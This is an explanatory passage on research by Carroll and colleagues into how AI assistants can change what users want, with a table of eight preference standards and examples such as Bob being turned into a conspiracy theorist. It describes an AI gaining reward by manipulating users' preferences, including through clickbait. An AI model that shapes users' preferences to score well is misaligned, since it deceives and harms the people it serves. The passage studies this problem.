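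In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his assistant shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. The first exposure scores -100 points by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones, so the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate it.

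Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an AI could try to satisfy:

| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person's at the end | Any change that leaves the person satisfied counts as a success |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to views they might have outgrown, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
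| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The AI can still use clickbait, and can't carry out useful long-term plans |
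| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person's preferences |
| Those of every possible version of the person, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only option |

The first four standards, the sixth and the seventh can permit unwanted influence. The fifth and eighth avoid it but may forbid nearly everything. Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't fully solve the problem, because a short horizon rules out slow manipulation but also leaves out long-term costs. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

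Hindsight ratings come close to the second standard. They expose a false claim about a screen's resolution, but Alice's bad diet would still be rated well if she ended up content with it. Path-specific objectives resemble the fourth standard and also give up some beneficial influence.

Teachers, therapists and good advisers also change what people want. A student who hated statistics may come to enjoy it, and a tutor that avoided causing this would be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational or therapeutic chatbot. They also show that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems objectionable or desirable, depending on the story. If Bob's assistant encouraged him to exercise, the first session might lower his score by 100 points and each later one raise it by 100, as with the conspiracy theories. To tell the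 cases apart, we need facts that the scores don't include, such as whether his new beliefs are true and whether the assistant was open about what it was doing.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of changing preferences. They suggest that future models could include people's preferences about how their own preferences change. For example, someone might welcome a tutor that makes them enjoy statistics but object to a chatbot that makes them depend on praise. Alice expressed such a preference when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. The assistant would still need a rule for how long to follow that request, since she might later have a good reason to change her mind.
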